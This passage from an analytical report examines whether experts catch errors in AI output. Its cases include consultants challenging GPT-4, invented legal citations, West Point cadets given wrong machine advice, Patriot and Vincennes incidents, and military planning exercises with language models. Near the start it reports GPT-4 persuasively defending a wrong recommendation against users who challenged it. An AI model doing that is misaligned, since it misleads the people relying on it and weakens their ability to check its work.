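Experiments on political issues suggest that this kind of reply can persuade people. The Decoder reports that models prompted to supply many facts and much evidence were 27% more persuasive in these experiments than models with basic prompts. But persuading a member of the public about a political question differs from talking a consultant out of a conclusion that the consultant can test against a spreadsheet.

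The transcripts don't show what the consultants came to believe after reading GPT-4's replies, so they are not enough to support two claims made about the study. Randazzo told Walsh that users are persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output, and his colleague Hila Lifshitz said that the whole practice of keeping a human in the loop is compromised. Many of the consultants who challenged GPT-4 may have recommended the right brand anyway. A comparison of their results with everyone else's would be hard to interpret, because they chose to challenge the model and may have been the most careful consultants. A better test would randomly assign some consultants to question the model and others to check its answer on their own.

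The earlier results show that this persuasion could not have caused all of the wrong recommendations. The accuracy figures for the two GPT-4 groups imply that about 85 of the 244 consultants recommended the wrong brand. Even if GPT-4 had persuaded all 72 challengers to choose the wrong brand, at least 13 of the wrong recommendations would have come from consultants who never challenged it in the chat. The true number is probably much higher, since some challengers presumably chose the right brand.

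Downes, an education researcher, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a single correct answer. If the best brand were a matter of opinion, it would have been reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its choice. But nearly 85% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand, which suggests that the evidence favoured one answer fairly clearly. The model's age is a stronger objection. A newer model might correct its mistake when challenged, or it might change its answer after any challenge, including a mistaken one. Either way, its reply would not be independent evidence, because the model would be assessing its own work.

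The researchers recommend checking the model's claims outside the chat, which seems right whether or not the model's arguments persuade users. An officer who doubts that the enemy reserve is three hours away should measure the road on a map instead of asking the model to justify the figure.

### Invented authorities in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing authorities, mainly earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent a decision or a quotation from a real one. Unlike the error in the brand case, these errors take little judgement to find. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited decision exists.

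*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, is the best-known count of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill. Invented citations are the most common type of error, according to Social Science Space's analysis of incidents up to December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent.

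Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the database for Stanford's law school and found that people representing themselves made up the majority of the American cases, as Willison reported in October 2025. The total number of cases is therefore not a count of lawyers' mistakes.

Some of the cases involve experienced lawyers at large firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief. He sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who used it in the brief they filed. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, found in May 2025 that nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

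Wilner's own part in the case is more informative about expertise. He wrote that the cited authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him when he first read the brief. Despite his experience as a judge, he did not recognise that two of them were invented until he looked them up to learn more. When he asked the lawyers about those two citations, they filed a corrected brief that left out both but still contained at least six other errors.

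Judges have issued faulty documents too. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including false quotations. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the ruling. Both said the rulings were issued before their chambers had completed the usual review. Wingate had been a federal judge for nearly 40 years, but by his account the ruling went out without the full review in which he could have applied that experience.

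Specialised legal tools reduce the problem but do not remove it. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of real documents and gives the model what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The library gives as an example *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision. At a rate of 17%, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one false answer.

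These errors are common enough that looking up every citation is worth a few minutes. The lawyers in these cases may still have felt checking was unnecessary, especially if a respected colleague had sent them the text.

### Experts who checked and experts who did not

An expert can pass on an error after checking and misjudging it, or without checking it at all. Greater expertise might prevent the first, which is a failure of knowledge or judgement. Anyone can skip a check, so the remedy there is to make sure that somebody does it.

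An invented decision in a filed brief is strong evidence that nobody looked it up, because a search would have found nothing. Someone may still have read the sentence citing it and thought it plausible, as Wilner did. When a brief misdescribes a real decision, it is harder to tell what went wrong. The lawyer may never have opened the decision, or may have read it quickly and accepted the model's account of what it meant. Courts often establish that the description was wrong but not which of these happened.

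The physicians who sent flawed drafts unedited may likewise have judged them sound or barely read them. The consultants in the brand case had all the evidence they needed, but the results don't show how many of those who answered wrongly had read the interviews.

A staff product can contain both kinds of error. A junior officer with a list could have found the invented control measures in the brigade's AI drafts, but catching a march time based on the wrong kind of road requires someone who knows what the vehicles can do. The legal cases are relevant mainly to the first kind, and they suggest that rank offers little protection if each person in the chain assumes someone else has checked.

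Some courts now explicitly require this check. According to the UNC Law Library, one state's court rules require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A headquarters could adopt a similar rule for unit names, map references and control measures, and record who compared each one with its source. Such a rule would not catch faulty reasoning in an estimate whose references are all genuine.

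### The missing denominator

Charlotin's database records failures that a court exposed. It can't include the invented citations that lawyers removed before filing, so it gives no indication of how often they catch them:

$$\text{share caught} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{\text{errors caught} + \text{errors missed}}$$

The database records some of the errors that lawyers missed and none of those they caught, so it can't be used to calculate the share they caught. Two law firms could have the same public record, with one entry each, even if one had corrected 199 of 200 faulty AI drafts (99.5%) and the other had corrected one of two (50%).

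The growth in cases is ambiguous for the same reason. Lawyers may have become less careful, or more people may be using AI while the same proportion of errors gets through. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they probably find more. Comparing senior and junior lawyers would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group had filed and how many faults the drafts contained.

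The types of error in the database are also unrepresentative. Subtle errors are probably undercounted, because it is much harder to prove that a real decision fails to support an argument than to prove that a decision doesn't exist. Legal expertise should matter most for these subtle errors.

Courts nevertheless expose more mistakes than a headquarters is likely to. The opposing side has a strong interest in finding a false citation and can report it to the judge. The enemy may benefit from a mistake in an order, but will not report it to the staff that made it. A headquarters would therefore learn very little about how well its officers check drafts from a list of embarrassing orders. It has to record the errors they correct and have someone else search a sample of the approved documents for errors they missed.

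## Cadets, security professionals and air-defence crews given machine advice

Few researchers have given wrong machine advice to people in uniform. In the most direct test, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point followed an AI system's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. But the cadets had no experience as officers, so the result is weak evidence that experience protects against wrong advice.

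### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with either ten or seven seconds for each.

In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep their own or change it. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice was only a label, friendly or enemy, with no reasons given, so the experiment did not test how cadets respond to fluent errors.

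The comparison group came from an identical survey of the public in nine countries in 2022. It consisted of 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues based their main results only on the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so people could not check the advice independently. An officer comparing a machine's estimate with patchy intelligence is often in the same position.

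| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows describe the same kind of error with different denominators. The first row's denominator is every easy round with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make the error. The second row includes only rounds with wrong advice, and is adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, and people's background in AI and attitudes towards it.

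The raw counts confirm this. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%. If the advice was wrong in half of those rounds, they followed it in 7.8% of the 258 rounds where it was wrong. The same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. The second row is the relevant one for a commander who wants to know how often a reader accepts a wrong answer.

Even that row may understate the cadets' advantage. The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could change an answer only if it was right at first. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public probably had fewer right answers to overturn (a floor effect). If first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' right answers and about 35% of the public's.

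### Did the cadets reject right advice?

Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The figures probably don't support either conclusion. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 rounds where the advice was right. If there were about 258 of those rounds in total, the cadets rejected right advice almost 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

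After a rough adjustment, the cadets appear to have distinguished well between right and wrong advice. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the rounds with right advice and switched in about 29 of those. They would then have accepted about half of the right corrections and a tenth of the wrong ones.

If the public's first answers were right 52% of the time, as in practice, the same calculation gives the odd result that they would have accepted about 20% of right corrections and 35% of wrong ones. More likely, their first answers improved after practice. If 65% of those answers were right, the public accepted right and wrong corrections equally often, about 28% of the time. These figures are reconstructed from published totals, and Kahn and colleagues could resolve the uncertainty by reporting how often each group's first answer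 was right.

The cadets also changed their answers less often, after 14% of all recommendations compared with 23% for the public. (Elsewhere the paper gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, apparently on a different basis.) This reluctance did them little harm here, because advice that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers carries no information. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, the same reluctance could make them miss many good corrections.

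### What the cadets had that the public did not

The cadets averaged just under 23 years old and had not yet become second lieutenants. They had no years of service, so any expertise that protected them was skill at this small task or knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Being a cadet lowered the odds of following wrong advice by about 61%, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval roughly 19% to 81%). Practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI did not predict this error.

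Skill at the task may still be useful despite this result. Five practice rounds measure skill poorly, because someone who guesses every time has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right. The floor effect can also hide a benefit, because less skilled people have fewer right answers to abandon.

The measure of AI background is also only loosely related to knowing how AI systems fail. It combines two quiz questions with exposure to AI news, programming experience, type of degree, and whether people had used tools such as search engines and film recommendations and knew that these use AI. Its lack of effect is consistent with the finding that a 20-hour AI course did not protect physicians in Pakistan, but does not show whether a good course on AI errors would help.

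Other differences between the cadets and the public may explain the result. The cadets attended one selective American academy, while the public lived in nine countries. Seventy-two per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. The cadets also volunteered, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The regression adjusts for sex but not for nationality or for how seriously people took the task. Cadets may have tried harder because the survey came from the course director.

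The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem, because ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft from a guide does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person may know little more about AI than in 2022, and that the cadets' training is the more important difference. The first reply is convincing about people's ability to do the task, but not about their willingness to believe an AI system. In the third, they assume the effect of training that the comparison was supposed to test. They also write that some of the cadets' greater AI background is "undoubtedly" due to the spread of AI tools since 2022.

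Kahn and colleagues defend their choice of cadets by noting that West Point supplies many of the Army's future leaders and that cadets receive both military and AI training. This is a fair reason to study cadets, but they are no substitute for a major with fifteen years' service. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused the result, and they call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to the same errors.

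Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further than the study. It describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, but the cadets never used one. Testing the headline's claim about training would require assigning cadets to different kinds of training, which the study did not do. Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more careful when he told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

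Evidence from serving officers is much thinner. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The earlier military research they cite, by Lushenko and Sparrow, is about attitudes, and found people who trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. Such attitudes can predict behaviour poorly, as they did among the radiologists.

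### Advice from a "tested" system

The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. Cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% from those still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made no significant difference to either group.

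Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random whatever the description, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. Paying attention to test results is sensible outside the experiment, but here the cadets gave more trust to a claim about testing that they could not check.

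That matters for a headquarters because officers usually receive a drafting tool with some official approval. Someone may have tested it thoroughly on summaries of regulations but hardly at all on river crossings. An officer who is sensitive to evidence of testing could trust a bad estimate for a river crossing more than a careless colleague would. It would help to tell officers what the tests covered and how often the tool failed those tests.

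### Does knowing more about AI reduce reliance?

The public sample came from a larger study of about 9,000 adults, published in 2024. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know almost nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would trust it about the right amount. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

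The results seemed to fit. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top.

The fall at the top of the background scale matters most to anyone who hopes that AI education will protect officers, but it is also the least certain part of the result. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The 16% figure also appears to apply to a perfect score of 1, although the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. The published equation gives about 19% at 0.86, almost the same as for people with no background.

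The cadets' place on this curve is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' average score of 0.41 puts them further along it, towards well-judged reliance. In the simple averages, switching does peak at around 0.2 and then decline. But in the equation that adjusts for age, education and other factors, it peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet almost exactly where reliance is highest. The two studies calculated the score slightly differently, so neither placement is exact.

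A more basic limitation is that the curve shows how often people switched, not whether they were right to. Horowitz and Kahn do report that, among people with little confidence in their own ability at the task, accuracy after an AI correction rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. AI knowledge may therefore help weak performers use advice well, even if the overall curve is a poor guide to whether people do so.

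Skill was more clearly related to reliance here than at West Point. People who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. People who did better in practice relied less on the AI, but they were not necessarily better at recognising its errors.

The West Point study, which Horowitz and Kahn wrote with Samotin, suggests that there is reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from civilians. This conflicts with one of the arguments Horowitz and Kahn gave for surveying civilians, which was that there was no reason to expect a difference.

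### Security professionals who took little advice

The opposite problem appears in an experiment with people who had much longer careers. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 American national-security professionals, whose average age was 46, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Most of the professionals were US government employees or contractors.

Each person guessed a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts about events in 2016 and 2017. The forecasts concerned Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the date Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. Participants then saw an estimate and could revise their own. Everyone received the same numbers, but the researchers told some people that the numbers came from an algorithm and others that they came from human judges.

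The public gave more weight to advice when it was attributed to an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice whichever source it was attributed to, moving less than the usual 30% of the way towards it. They discounted the algorithm as part of a general resistance to advice, so "algorithm aversion" only partly describes their behaviour.

Logg and colleagues conclude that this resistance made the professionals less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, in which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible:

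$$\text{Brier score} = 2(p - o)^2$$

Accuracy was measured by comparing each forecast probability with the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The professionals and the public were about equally accurate when the advice supposedly came from people, but the public did better when it supposedly came from an algorithm.

The quality of the advice makes the explanation less certain. The algorithm's forecast for Tesla was good, with a score of 0.08 (lower is better), and its forecast for Britain was fair, at 0.42. But it gave only a 12% chance of the cyber sanctions, which came two days before the deadline, and scored 1.55. Its average across the three was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

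Ignoring the advice could therefore help or hurt, depending on the question and the person's first forecast. Someone who started at 50% on all three questions and moved halfway towards the advice would have scored about 0.25 on Tesla but 0.95 on the sanctions, and would have done worse overall than if they had ignored the advice. The professionals' lower accuracy may have had another cause, such as worse first forecasts. Comparing each group's accuracy before and after the advice would show whether resistance to it was the cause.

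The finding that the professionals took less advice is better supported. But working in national security does not make someone a skilled forecaster, and there is no particular reason to expect these professionals to be good at guessing weights or predicting car deliveries. They made forecasts at work more often than the public did, which is some evidence of practice but not of expertise in these tasks.

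Seniority could push officers in the same direction. A colonel who rarely changes a first estimate will seldom adopt a machine's wrong march time, but may also keep their own wrong figure after the machine gives a better one.

### Patriot crews and the USS *Vincennes*

Air-defence crews resemble experienced officers more than cadets do, because they train on a particular system and use it in war. In two well-known failures, crews seem to have made opposite mistakes.

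During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to human and machine failures that began when an automated aid failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The usual practice of relying on the system's automatic settings then made the error harder to stop.

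The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first incident, the loss of a Tornado jet and its two crew, gives more detail about training. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms.

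The crew's training may have made this error more likely. They had learned when to fire on a threat that the machine had identified correctly, which is a different skill from noticing that the identification is wrong. A staff course that teaches officers to turn good drafts into orders quickly could similarly leave them unprepared to notice a bad draft.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error, rejecting a correct identification of an Iranian airliner by the ship's AEGIS combat system. The ship attacked the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

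The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a type of identification code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can also use it. Crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code. The system held data that fitted an airliner, but the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, so they did not overrule a message identifying it as civilian.

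This makes the *Vincennes* a doubtful example of algorithm aversion. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack may have distorted how the crew read the data. If so, the crew believed they were acting on what the machine showed, rather than distrusting it. Some airline pilots in simulators similarly remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Telling such a crew to trust the system more would not have helped, but having someone read the altitude from the screen again might have.

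In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) attribute the contrast between Patriot and AEGIS to how each service organised its crews. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to AEGIS as biased towards the human. They argue that procedures, doctrine, training and certification can all build automation bias into an organisation. Efforts to reduce this bias can succeed, but accidents can still happen, especially under stress.

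That is a plausible account of the Patriot accidents, but three shootdowns cannot establish which approach is safer. They don't show how many false alarms Patriot crews caught, or how often AEGIS crews corrected a machine error. The two groups also faced different aircraft and threats.

The comparison suggests that protection against wrong advice depends partly on where an officer works. The same captain might question a machine's classification in a unit that trains with false alarms and accept it in one that rewards speed. A staff officer usually has more than a minute to check an estimate, but can lose much of that advantage in a headquarters that treats the machine's draft as the default.

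## Staff officers planning with language models

Officers have planned with language models in several recent exercises. Because trained planners used the models for staff work, these exercises are much closer to the case of the major reading an estimate than tests with mammograms or pictures of aircraft are. None of the published accounts describes planted errors or includes a count of the faults officers missed. But they do show that officers can find serious mistakes in machine-written plans, and they suggest that this is easiest when the officers have already worked out their own plan to compare with the draft.

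### Marine students and unfamiliar subjects

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early trial in which students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used Hermes, an experimental language model, to plan how to deter an adversary without fighting. Volunteers from the company Scale AI loaded the model with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. The students asked it factual questions, such as what a joint blockade is, and used it to refine their courses of action.

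The design team logged the questions and talked informally with the students, partly to learn when the model made things up, but Jensen and Tadross do not report how many answers were false. They found Hermes "outstanding" on questions about doctrine but noted that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting. A student who gets good answers about blockades could therefore trust a wrong sailing time. They call the trial a pilot, and Tadross managed Scale AI's defence and intelligence business, so independent confirmation of their favourable verdict would be useful.

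The Marine Corps Command and Staff College followed with a longer trial. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report that a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. Their evidence came from student surveys and the vendor's usage figures, which cannot show when a student believed a wrong answer.

Students used the model most at the start, when a planning team studies its mission and gathers ideas. Fewer used it later, but those who did rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence brought better results. But the ratings may have risen only because the students who noticed more faults had stopped using the model.

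Officers turned to the model mainly for subjects outside their own specialty. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when he had to plan something else, such as supply. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, felt little need for the model and often found its answers redundant. Using the model to learn the basics of an unfamiliar subject is sensible, but this pattern meant that its answers went mostly to people who were poorly placed to spot mistakes. Specialists who might have spotted them had no reason to read the answers.

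Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their own analysis with the model's at set points throughout the process. They propose this to get more use out of the tool, but it would also mean that specialists form a view before they see the model's work.

### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report less encouraging results from the US Army War College. In an experiment with staff officers from a theater army, the Army's headquarters for a whole region, language models did not calculate reliably, could not really reason about geography, and lost information once a session exceeded the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

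A forgotten constraint is harder to notice than a wrong sum or distance, which anyone can check with a calculator or a map. Suppose a planner mentions in the first hour that the only port will close on the tenth day, and the model has lost that remark by the fifth hour. It can then write a supply plan that reads well, and only someone who remembers the closure will object. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say how many failures there were or how many the officers noticed at the time. They accept that the technology has already improved, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

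Wilcox and Metcalf also describe a wargame on 18 July 2025, during a course for theater army staff. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. Its plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

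The officers found the fault, which took some understanding of what the plan required, but only after they had accepted the plan. One of them defended it even after the others had seen what was wrong. Similarly, one airline pilot chose the computer's poor route and later said he preferred the other. The wargame is a single case, and planners without a machine also overlook shortages, so it can't show how much the tool contributed. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

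In another exercise that month, officers training as Army strategists proposed American policy after a Chinese cyber attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students left it out of their proposals, and the model never raised it. The lead facilitator noticed the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models can't reason about situations without precedent, but one omission is weak support for such a broad conclusion. It is better evidence that officers can't always catch a model's omissions by comparing its work with their own. Here both had left out Taiwan, so a comparison would not have revealed the gap.

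The model probably did not cause the students to omit Taiwan. The facilitator said that student proposals had neglected Taiwan since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. The students also did not simply defer to the model, since their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

### Turning a spoken plan into an order

The brigade staff whose drafts contained inverted phase lines and invented control measures had used AI differently. In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains describe how the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added details. A tool transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format.

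The model was transcribing a plan the staff had devised, so the officers had an independent version to compare with the draft. An inverted phase line contradicts the map the planner had pointed at, and an invented control measure appears in neither the transcript nor the division's order. Even an officer who checks neither document has a good chance of noticing such errors after spending twenty minutes explaining or hearing where each unit should go.

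This protection has gaps. A brigade order covers subjects that a talk about manoeuvre may leave out, such as supply and communications. When the model fills in something nobody said, it is creating that part of the plan rather than transcribing it, and the added sentence looks no different from the rest. This may explain some of the march times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes, although the captains don't say where those figures came from. Transcription also preserves the planner's own mistakes while making the wording tidier. And people can easily read what they meant into a sentence that now means something else.

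The staff also used AI before they had a plan to compare. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send its battalions a warning order (an early notice that lets them start preparing) within an hour. The captains judged this extraction faster and less prone to error than searching by hand, but they give no error count for either method. An officer who did not read the division's order separately would be unlikely to notice a task the tool had missed.

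When the staff developed courses of action, the planner worked by hand with the commander and operations officer and did not ask the AI for options. The captains defend this limit by arguing that such choices need tactical imagination and are the commander's responsibility. Working by hand also gave the staff the version they later needed to check the order.

The brigade's executive officer used an AI tool for a task in which a bad answer did little harm. The officer had it generate pointed questions to take to a meeting, such as what would happen to the plan for artillery and other fires if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A good question prompts officers to re-examine the plan using their own knowledge, and a poor one wastes only a minute.

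### Judging a plan that the model originated

When the model proposes the course of action itself, the officer has no transcript to compare it with. The officer can still catch a wrong distance or unit name by checking the map and the higher headquarters' order, but not determine from them whether the main attack should go north or south of the river. To judge that, the officer can rely on general experience or work out an alternative, which uses up much of the time the tool saved.

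Officers can also ask a language model to explain its advice, but Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin warn in another article for the Modern War Institute that the explanation could be another hallucination. They mention an officer at an Army workshop who worried about recommending a machine-generated course of action to his commander without being able to explain why.

Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, tested how well an adapted version of Palantir's commercial AIP platform could create plans for a battalion. They fine-tuned a model on military manuals and other documents, then gave the system scenarios that senior military professionals had written. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, handled map graphics poorly and gave inconsistent outputs. The researchers were looking for these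 limits, so the study provides little evidence about whether a busy battalion staff would notice them.

Officers can easily test a model's advice by asking the same question twice. If the model recommends attacking in the north the first time and in the south the second, it has little basis for its choice, and the officer knows to think about it. Two identical answers are less informative, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

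### The Air Force's machine-made courses of action

In 2025, the US Air Force compared machine-made plans with human ones in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the work was battle management, in which crews direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Companies built the tools, some of which may not have been language models. The series is therefore better evidence about judging machine-made plans than about spotting errors in fluent prose.

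Officials described the first experiment, in April, as a clear success. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon's claim that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decision quality. Later experiments produced more detail and disagreement.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan sequences of actions across air, sea, space and cyber |
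| People | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes per plan; 48% viable |
| Machines | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |
| Officials' qualifications | Some machine options would not work | Unfamiliar problems; data specially prepared for the best tool |

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account of DASH 2, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days after the account was released, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described the errors as subtle rather than blatant, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a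 tool choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

The two statements are compatible if the human plans contained about as many faults. Henley also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If the people were also right about 70% of the time, "on par" would be accurate, but a commander would still get wrong recommendations about 30% of the time from either source.

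The volume of output makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Even if 90% were valid, each set of 300 would contain about 30 bad solutions, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check all 300. In practice, officers would look only at the few solutions the software ranked highest, so the share of bad solutions among those matters more than the overall share, but the published accounts don't include the figure for top-ranked solutions.

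In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues for starting with narrow uses, in which operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. This is a partial remedy, because operators can compare the AI's advice with a rough answer of their own. An experienced weapons officer who expects two or three sensible pairings for a target will probably stop at a strange one, but may not know what to expect from a plan that combines satellites, jammers and a drifting ship.

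DASH 3 used problems of that complex kind. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says the best tool's courses of action were 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for the humans. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, but the company behind the best tool had reworked all the data into a form its software could use.

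The comparison also sets the best tool from six competing companies against people in general. That tool probably benefited from some luck as well as quality, and the average tool presumably did worse. The 97% is therefore a poor guide to how a tool that a headquarters bought in advance would perform, and the 48% does not represent experts working in their own field.

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither account names the judges, defines "viable" or establishes whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The judges could find faults in plans when assigned to look for them, which is some evidence in favour of expertise. But if they missed the faults in a plan, they would have counted it as viable, which would have raised the score. Similarly, Ohlund says his team observed no hallucinations, but the team could have missed some. Even if monitors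 could recognise every hallucination, finding none in 100 outputs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Another reason DASH 3 does not prove that the earlier faults had gone is that its simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Depending on what they announced, a plan that ignored the effect of cloud on an infrared weapon might not have counted as a failure.

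A participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust in the system. This is consistent with the 97%, because a viable plan can still need more work. Her description shows that she used the tool's output as a starting point. Officers who work like this may improve a plan's details without asking whether its central idea is right.

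A tool that good would also discourage officers from checking its plans. Suppose it produces 200 plans, of which six are not viable. An officer who rejects 80% of the unviable plans and 20% of the viable ones would catch about five of the six but also reject about 39 viable plans. Only about one rejection in nine would be justified, and an officer who learned this from experience would probably start rejecting fewer plans.

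### Later exercises

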